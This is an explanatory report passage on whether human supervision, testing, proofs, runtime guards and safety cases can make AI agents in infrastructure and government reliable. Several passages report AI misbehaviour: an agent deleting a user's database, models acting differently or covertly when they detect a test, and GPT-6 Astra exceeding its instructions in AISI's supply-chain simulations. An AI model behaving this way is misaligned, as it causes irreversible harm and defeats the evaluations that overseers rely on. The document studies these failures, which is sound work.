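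The details of that failure were still disputed three weeks later. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. The manufacturer's parent company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it had received no such request. On 2 December the Transportation Secretary asked for an independent investigation. Crane, by comparison, published his account of the PocketOS deletion the day after it happened.

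## Whether human supervision makes these systems more reliable

An operator deciding whether an agent can run alone should compare it with the same agent under realistic human supervision, in which people sometimes get tired and miss checks. Human involvement alone does little to guarantee reliability. Jason Lemkin was working with the Replit agent when it deleted his database, and Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which an investigator had been involved.

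### How closely people watch agents

In 2025 most agents in business use took only a few steps before a person intervened. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, with 86 responses about systems that already served users or were on trial with them. Among the 60 responses that gave the number of steps, 68% of agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Teams deliberately kept runs short because reliability was their biggest problem. One agent that investigated computer faults could not change anything and only wrote reports for engineers.

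These figures probably describe careful, successful projects better than they describe agents in general. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference, an online course and their own professional networks. Projects that had already failed would not have qualified. Pan and colleagues do not present the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced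 users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in, though experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, which is an upper limit because the model that classified the records sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Almost half of the actions were software engineering, and the data cover only one company's models.

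*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 code changes that the Copilot agent proposed in late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 58% of cases, no developer sent the agent back to do more work. Projects accepted 62% of these changes, compared with 78% of the changes where a developer had intervened. This does not prove that intervention improved the code, since developers may only bother to correct a change that already looks promising.

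The newest survey suggests that people who check an agent's results carefully may not check its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

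Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more careless approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid panel, and rejected 380 of 583 submissions as duplicate, rushed or otherwise unreliable. The sample is therefore not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

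### Attention and skill

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine work on which operators used to practise and leaves them the hardest cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a more capable system therefore leaves its operator less ready to intervene when it matters most. For example, an engineer may have to run pumps by hand during a flood after two years of not doing so.

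People supervising a machine lose attention much sooner than they lose skill. Psychologists call it complacency when people stop properly checking a machine that usually works, and automation bias when they accept its wrong suggestions. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found both problems in experts and beginners. Complacency arose mainly when people had other tasks to do at the same time, as anyone does who supervises an agent while doing their own job.

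Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. They recommend deliberate pauses in the software, rotation of supervisors, and regular practice of the underlying work. Theirs is a position paper, not an experimental study, and much of the evidence they cite about agents is early or self-reported by users.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people pay attention when they approve a coding agent's actions. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier that automatically reviews each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same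 commands (89%).

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check performed equally well throughout. It missed only six commands that a tester caught, so combining the two would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The result favours a product that Anthropic sells, and testers working on a stranger's code had less to lose than a company working on its own. The test also counted only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. In real use, though, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests are presumably safe, but such a high rate gives little evidence that people read them carefully. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have used the automatic check by default.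 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

HSE typically assumes that a plant operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, while the testers failed almost nine times in ten. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but the dangerous command looked like every other request. Someone who had to approve each decision of the five-minute cooling controller would also get no warning of a wrong one. Spending 30 seconds on each decision would take 876 hours a year. If about one decision in 10,000 were wrong and the reviewer caught 5% of the errors, the reviews would prevent about one error every two years.

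Weak checks also lower the reliability that calculations based on them can guarantee. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, if checks repair 99% of faulty states, there is at least a 96% chance that no step leaves an error in place. That minimum falls to 67% if checks repair 90%, and to about 1% if they repair 13.6%, the testers' rate. The formula comes from Li and colleagues, who therefore want operators to measure how well a check works in the actual setup, including how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

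People pay attention to some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they have evidently read it. Asking for approval rarely, and only for important choices, may therefore catch more problems than asking constantly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes commercial systems in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and continues only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision. It also warns that attackers could tire reviewers with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary.

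### When a person makes the final decision

In many offices, a person receives an AI system's recommendation and then decides, rather than watching the system work. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People made the final decision in more than 95% of them. The paper measured each difference as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

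The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

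Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or reasons made no significant difference in these experiments.

Their data end in June 2023 and mostly concern older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, and found the same pattern. In the 171 results that also reported how the AI scored alone, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). They tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

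If these averages hold in practice, giving humans the final decision will reduce accuracy at more and more tasks as AI improves. But the experiments pooled measures such as accuracy and quality, which may not reflect how much harm each mistake does. For example, a supervisor who overrules ten good pump settings and stops one that would have flooded a street lowers average accuracy but still leaves the city better off.

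Governments often require a person to make or confirm an automated decision. Ben Green studied such rules and argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to do the checking the rules require, and that the rules can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate. Li and colleagues cite his work as a reason to doubt oversight requirements that nobody has tested with the people and software involved. His work does not justify having no check, since Robodebt sent out false debts without one.

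### The strike on a school in Minab

People were formally in charge when a US missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* puts the deaths at more than 150, mostly children, and other reports put them above 170. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper insisted that humans approved the strike, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News.

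Press accounts differ on what caused the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, the *New York Times* reported a preliminary US finding that the United States was responsible, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that, according to the reported findings, the cause was outdated targeting data. The *Los Angeles Times*, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and military systems did not share their data. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.

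Bloomberg reported in September that some military staff had relied too heavily on Maven to select targets and had also used flawed intelligence and old images. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Erfan (2026) notes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased internal review. The post's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI.

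Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had not formally released any findings more than 120 days after the strike, and *Newsweek* reported the same in late November. Whether Maven or Claude singled out the school, what the reviewers saw, and how long they had to decide have therefore not been publicly established. In later tests by the evaluation company Vals, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials that presented the images as real. The tests used a simplified scenario and do not show that any AI model contributed to the strike.

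If the reports of outdated data are right, the reviewers and the software may have relied on the same outdated information. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A second reviewer with the same file would probably have approved the strike too, but someone who compared recent images with old ones might not have.

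### Accountability, stopping and changed circumstances

Supporters of human supervision argue not only that it catches errors but also that somebody must answer for a decision. An organisation can take responsibility without having a person approve each decision. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, according to Li and colleagues.

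Naming an individual supervisor can obscure who is responsible. Li and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zones" for operators who take a disproportionate share of the blame for harm they lacked the evidence, time or authority to prevent. Where the law requires an official's signature, the official needs to be able to refuse to sign.

The power to stop a system is easier to justify on grounds of reliability, because it helps even when nobody foresaw the fault, as in the AWS outage. Li and colleagues also cite a theoretical result, the Off-Switch Game, in which a machine that is uncertain whether its action serves a person's goal does better by letting the person stop it, provided the person judges correctly. In practice, someone also has to notice that something is wrong, and nobody at Anthropic noticed Claude's false police tip for 72 days.

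People also learn of changes that a system's records do not contain. In Minab, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report, the analyst supplied this kind of knowledge, and the organisation lost it. In another case Li and colleagues mention, the Australian government published a report from the consultancy Deloitte that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error became known only after a university researcher, who had no formal role as a supervisor, alerted the media. An agency that runs an agent may therefore gain more from an easy way for outsiders to report mistakes than from another reviewer who sees only the agent's file.

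### Required oversight and human speed

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI object that constant human oversight limits a system to the speed of its overseers and gives up the autonomy the system was meant to provide. The objection is strong for fast systems. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can review 960 in an eight-hour shift. An agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions a day, and reviewing them all would take 90 such shifts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that systems may pass this point unnoticed, long before anything fails.

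The objection that people are too slow to supervise these systems is weaker where decisions are slower and each affects somebody's livelihood. Michigan issued about 2,700 fraud findings a month that nobody appealed. Six full-time employees could have read them all, spending 20 minutes on each. That would have cost little compared with the later refunds, but the employees would also have needed the authority to question the rule about missing forms.

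Li and colleagues call human judgment an "ineliminable" requirement, but only for setting and revising goals, so their position allows systems to act at machine speed. They accept automating routine checks once someone has validated them. They also cite experiments in which a weaker but trusted AI model and a limited number of human audits made it safer to use a stronger, untrusted model, without requiring a person to approve every action.

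Part of their case is a proof that no algorithm can determine in advance, for every program in a broad enough class, whether the program will keep its goal forever, so some checking has to continue during operation. Because the proof covers the whole class and an unlimited future, it does not rule out a guarantee for one simple controller over one year. It also does not show that the checker must be human, so the requirement for people still rests on the premise that they should decide what a system is for.

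That premise is easy to respect in a cooling plant but harder in a benefits office, where an agent has to interpret the rules in every unusual case. Thousands of consistent interpretations can create a policy that no minister approved, even if no single one changes the agency's goal. Officials could detect this through random checks of the kind Michigan lacked, if they asked whether they would have made the rule that the decisions imply.

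## How far reliability can be verified before and during deployment

People who approve every action a system takes catch few of its errors, so an operator needs evidence that the system rarely makes dangerous ones. The most direct evidence comes from running the system and counting its failures. This works well for modest targets, but a target ten times stricter takes ten times as much testing.

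### The rule of three

If a system has a constant failure rate, an operator who has seen it run for n hours without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a system with failure rate λ has an e^(−λn) chance of running for n hours without a failure, and that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, when λ is 3/n.

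A year has 8,760 hours, so a clean year shows only that the rate is below 3.4 in 10,000 per hour, or three failures a year. Stricter limits take much longer to confirm:

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Source of the limit | Failure-free time for one system | Failure-free time for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1, and HSE's limit for control systems without a safety rating | 34 years | 12 days |
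| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failure conditions in airliners | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The cooling controller, which makes a decision every five minutes, needed an error rate of about one in 10 million decisions. To confirm that rate, it would have to make 31 million decisions in a row without an error, which would take about 300 years.

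In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot measure the reliability of software that has to be this dependable.

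*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

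Waymo's 271 million driverless miles almost match the first of these distances, but the calculation assumes no deaths and a car that never changes.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that make decisions slowly in use but that testers can run quickly, which may be testable even against very strict targets. If a simulator could check one of the cooling controller's decisions every tenth of a second, 31 million checks would take 36 days. It would have to reproduce hot days, faulty sensors and busy periods as often as they really occur, and the testers would need a way to tell whether each decision was right. Both are feasible for a chiller, but a benefits agency would need 31 million realistic claims with known answers.

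### Evidence from before the test

Testing need not start from complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's initial beliefs with the test results. If the observer has no initial opinion and the system runs for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

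t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor starts without strong beliefs about a system's reliability, a year without failure gives only a 50% chance of a second. Strong initial confidence in the system raises that chance, but the result then depends mostly on that confidence rather than on the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have been almost as confident of the million hours before the test as after it.

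A developer's good record provides only some of this initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n of a developer's past projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. This calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

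Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a more cautious method. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the system already meets a very strict goal, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. When the goal is much stricter than the failure rate p that the assessor wants to rule out, the confidence after n clean miles is approximately

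θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs it to drive 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. By the same formula, 90% initial confidence would cut the time needed to meet HSE's limit from 34 years to about eight and a half.

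The initial 90% belief needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers know how to verify those. An agent that controls a plant directly has no such subsystem to support the belief. The advantage of strong initial beliefs also disappears when failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, the cautious method requires 79 billion miles, about 16 times as many as the classical calculation.

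### Running many copies

A thousand copies of a system accumulate operating hours a thousand times as fast as one, but they may all face the same conditions. Suppose a controller fails only in a severe regional heatwave, which occurs once in 20 years on average. If 1,000 buildings in the region use the controller for one year, there is a 95% chance that no such heatwave occurs in that time. The operator then has 1,000 building-years without a failure, but the controller may still fail in every building during the next heatwave. For faults triggered by shared conditions, the operator learns about as much from running one copy for a year as from running 1,000.

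Copies that vote on each decision are also hard to verify, because their errors overlap. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were one in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century would probably find none, and the engineers might conclude that the programs fail independently. The system would fail over 300 times as often as they believed. To rule this out, they would have to test the complete voting system for as long as they would test a single program with the same reliability target.

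### Changed conditions and changed models

A test predicts performance only if later operation resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability result from one environment into a prediction for another. An AI agent that controls pumps may do worse in a city with old pipes than it did when tested in a city with new ones, even if its software is identical.

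Updates cause the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. Its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% certainty it must drive 170 million, more than the original did, because the assessor's strong initial confidence applied only to the old version.

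Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after about three months. One copy of an agent can run for roughly 2,200 hours in that time, and running that long without a failure rules out only failure rates above one in 700 hours. An operator can keep using an old model if the developer continues to offer it, but then gives up any improvements in the new one.

The rate at which failures decline as developers fix faults is a limited guide to future reliability. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyze, the mean time to failure rose more slowly as testing went on. Total testing time was 22 times the program's mean time to failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th. Gains slow because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse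 than the one it removes.

Poor records make all these calculations less trustworthy. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to let a driverless car carry out its plan. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without separating the two kinds, even assessors who try to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A water company that logged only "agent error" would have the same problem, because a needless alarm and a missed leak would look alike.

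### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a cooling controller, a language model can detect that it is being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. It may behave well because it predicts that someone will check, or take risks because it treats nothing in the test as real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. Each model judged whether 746 records of conversations and agent runs came from tests (413 did) or real use (333 did). Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones.

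The result depends partly on which model wrote the records. All the models in one comparison rated text by Claude as more typical of real use than text by GPT or Gemini models, so the researchers had to correct for this bias. *EvalDetectBench* also measures only whether a model can identify a test when asked, not whether an agent considers whether it is being tested while it works.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, so some apparent gains from safety training may reflect awareness of the test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that this awareness had little effect on the answers of reasoning models that anyone can download. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming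 in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

Developers usually check whether a model recognises tests by having another model search its written reasoning for remarks about them. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies such cases using a model trained to leave a marker in its output when it infers that it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

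The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem when it examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) reports that the model often considered whether parts of its environment were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going beyond its instructions. It seemed to do so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

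AISI had worked to make the simulation realistic. Another model ran it and could go back and correct its mistakes when GPT-6 Astra noticed them. GPT-6 Astra still found some real inaccuracies, but it also wrongly claimed that a 64-character string was suspicious because it had only 63 characters. It sometimes described the same target as real and as simulated at different points in a single run.

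Souly and colleagues think the model's awareness of the simulation may have contributed to the behaviour, but they cannot tell how much. The model's remarks about the simulation may have been excuses rather than evidence of the cause. The researchers find the results concerning either way, because the model often continued when it was unsure whether its target was real, and because its instructions also applied in a simulation.

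### Formal proof

Testing covers a sample of a system's possible inputs, whereas a formal proof can establish that a program has a stated property for all of them. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, an Anthropic announcement from October 2026, reports that Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

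For one library that supports RISC-V processors, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error. It applies only to inputs up to a set size and to programs that do one thing at a time. The second condition matters for infrastructure because the AWS outage began when two programs worked on the same records at once. Engineers can also write proofs about programs that run simultaneously, but they have to state and prove that requirement separately.

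Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in formal proofs. The first is that a proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this much less likely, as automatic checking now does. The second is harder to remove, because a proof applies to a mathematical description of the product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. For example, a program may be proved to close a valve when the reported water level reaches two metres, but if the sensor sticks at one metre, the valve will stay open and the street will flood.

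Proofs about code also don't establish whether most of an agent's decisions are correct. They can show that the software sends the agent's command to the right pump, but not that the pump should start. To prove that, somebody would have to specify mathematically when the pump should start, and an ordinary rule-based program could then probably control it. In government, the specification may be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wrongly calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, and formal verification could have confirmed only that the software averaged them correctly.

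Engineers also have to plan for formal verification from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such verification is manageable only if the system's design lends itself to it. In a system that includes an AI agent, this favours keeping the part that needs to be verified small and separate from the model.

### Runtime guards

A runtime guard is a simple mechanism, verified separately from the controller, that blocks or replaces any action that would leave the operating envelope. Salako and Muhammad describe a common arrangement for driverless cars. One channel, usually based on machine learning, proposes an action. A second checks it, and a selector either passes it on or switches to a fallback, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. In Google's cooling system, the local controls similarly check each setting before applying it.

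Using a guard to check a controller's proposals appears to make testing much easier. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous setting once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one such proposal in 1,000. A dangerous setting would then take effect once in a million hours. An operator would need 342 years without such a failure to confirm that rate directly with 95% confidence. Confirming the two rates separately would take about four months of operation without a dangerous proposal and 3,000 tests in which the guard blocks every dangerous proposal.

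Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, reject this shortcut for driverless cars because different vehicles make different mistakes, so a monitor's effectiveness can't be measured separately from the vehicle it monitors. A guard that stops all 3,000 planted errors may miss the errors the controller actually makes. The objection is strong when the guard has to judge whether a traffic situation is dangerous, but weaker when it enforces a fixed maximum temperature, because it can reject every setting above the maximum, whatever mistake produced it.

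Once a guard is in service, its successes are hard to count. If it brakes a car and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using data logged before it and a model of how other drivers would have reacted. The accuracy of the reconstruction therefore depends on that model. An operator who skips this work may count every intervention as a success and keep a guard that mostly interrupts good decisions.

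Guards also need a safe fallback, and a power grid may not have one during a shortage, when every available action cuts off somebody's power. In a benefits office, no simple program can recognise a wrong decision, but one could block an agent from stopping a payment before the claimant has had a hearing. Such a rule would have prevented some of the worst harm in Michigan, where the agency seized tax refunds before it reviewed people's evidence, but it would not have made the fraud findings more accurate.

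### Safety cases

No single method is enough for a complex system, so engineers combine evidence from several methods in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For a water company, the main claim might be that an agent cannot cause unsafe chlorine levels. The argument would cover the guard on the dosing pump, a second, separate sensor that checks the water, and the response if either failed. The evidence might include proofs, test results and maintenance records. A reviewer can challenge each step, for example by asking what happens if both sensors need recalibrating at the same time.

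Regulators differ in how much statistical evidence they expect. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation authorities rely on disciplined development to control design faults, so airliner software enters service without a statistical demonstration that it meets the failure limit of one in a billion. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a case in two parts, one showing that the developers worked to a high standard and the other giving independent grounds for confidence, including statistical tests. This approach usually works because the systems it covers have less extreme reliability targets and form part of several layers of protection.

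Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development record followed by a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They also criticised the informal way many arguments combine evidence. More recent methods update reliability estimates during operation. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for machine-learning components, with separate estimates for different situations, so good performance in daylight does not automatically raise confidence in performance at night.

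*EvalDetectBench* notes that evaluations supply the main evidence for safety cases for AI models across the industry. If a model behaves differently under test, every claim that depends on those evaluations becomes weaker. A safety case for an infrastructure agent is therefore stronger if its most important claims rest on guards and limited permissions, which work whether or not the agent recognises a test. Rabanser and colleagues point out that certification in aviation and nuclear power also requires explicit treatment of rare, severe failures.

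### Staged release and monitoring

Operators can also start on a small scale and expand as the evidence grows, so that they need a more modest claim at each stage. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a 90% probability that a fleet of cars will have no accident caused by its self-driving functions in the next year. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation for which the risk stays acceptable, and it lengthens as the system runs without mishap.

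If ten pumping stations run for a year without a failure, the operator has ten failure-free station-years. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance that the next 1.1 station-years will also be failure-free. Ten stations take about six weeks to run that long in total, but 100 stations take only four days. Because a larger fleet gets through the predicted period sooner, Bishop and colleagues use their calculation to limit how quickly a fleet may grow. Their method also takes account of earlier evidence, which can lengthen that period.

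The approach suits some systems better than others. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars sold to millions of people with self-driving metro trains and mining trucks, which do limited jobs in protected places. An agent that runs one type of pump at similar stations is like the mining truck, while one that runs every city service is closer to the car.

An operator can begin with no physical risk by letting the agent recommend actions while another controller runs the plant, as Google did before 2018. The agent receives real data, but not data on the effects of its own decisions. Later stages put people at risk. If a water utility starts with one station, the households that station serves are in no less danger than they would be in a full release. A small release also gives little warning of faults that appear only when thousands of copies need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

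Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because conditions and models keep changing. It helps only if it detects failures that don't set off an alarm, like Claude's false police tip, and if someone can return the system to an earlier stage.

### Outside evaluators

Developers and operators have an interest in a favourable result, so independent testers can add credibility if they have enough access. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it could read the model's full written reasoning and ran the model without the safeguards that normally block harmful cyber activity. This let the testers study the model itself, but the results do not show how often such activity would get past the safeguards in ordinary use.

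AISI also imitated long runs by starting most of the tests with a prepared summary of work the agent had supposedly done already, like the summaries that compaction produces. Testers can then control the starting point without carrying out a long run. But this method cannot show whether the agent would have written a sound summary itself, or what errors it would have accumulated along the way.

Souly and colleagues say that they tested a limited number of scenarios for one kind of misconduct, and very probably missed others. An outside evaluation of a model does not cover the pumps, permissions and staff of a particular water company. A model that is safe at one site could be dangerous at another that gives it wider powers. An operator would therefore need an independent test of the whole installation, repeated after important changes.

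### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to its preamble, safety components protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A water pressure monitor is one example. An agent that only schedules pumps might therefore fall outside the category, even though its mistakes could cut off the water supply. The Act separately covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

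The law requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law does not require a person to approve every action, so it allows unsupervised operation as long as effective oversight remains possible.

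Under the EU AI Act, developers of AI systems for infrastructure normally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. They must notify the authorities of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. The Act originally applied its high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. For infrastructure and public benefits, the new date would be 2 December 2027 at the latest.

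In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, which is not legally binding, advises operators to consider first whether AI suits the task, then to test it thoroughly, keep people involved in important decisions, and make sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

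Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a maximum failure rate. An operator who wants one has to take it from an engineering standard such as IEC 61508 and find evidence that the system meets it.
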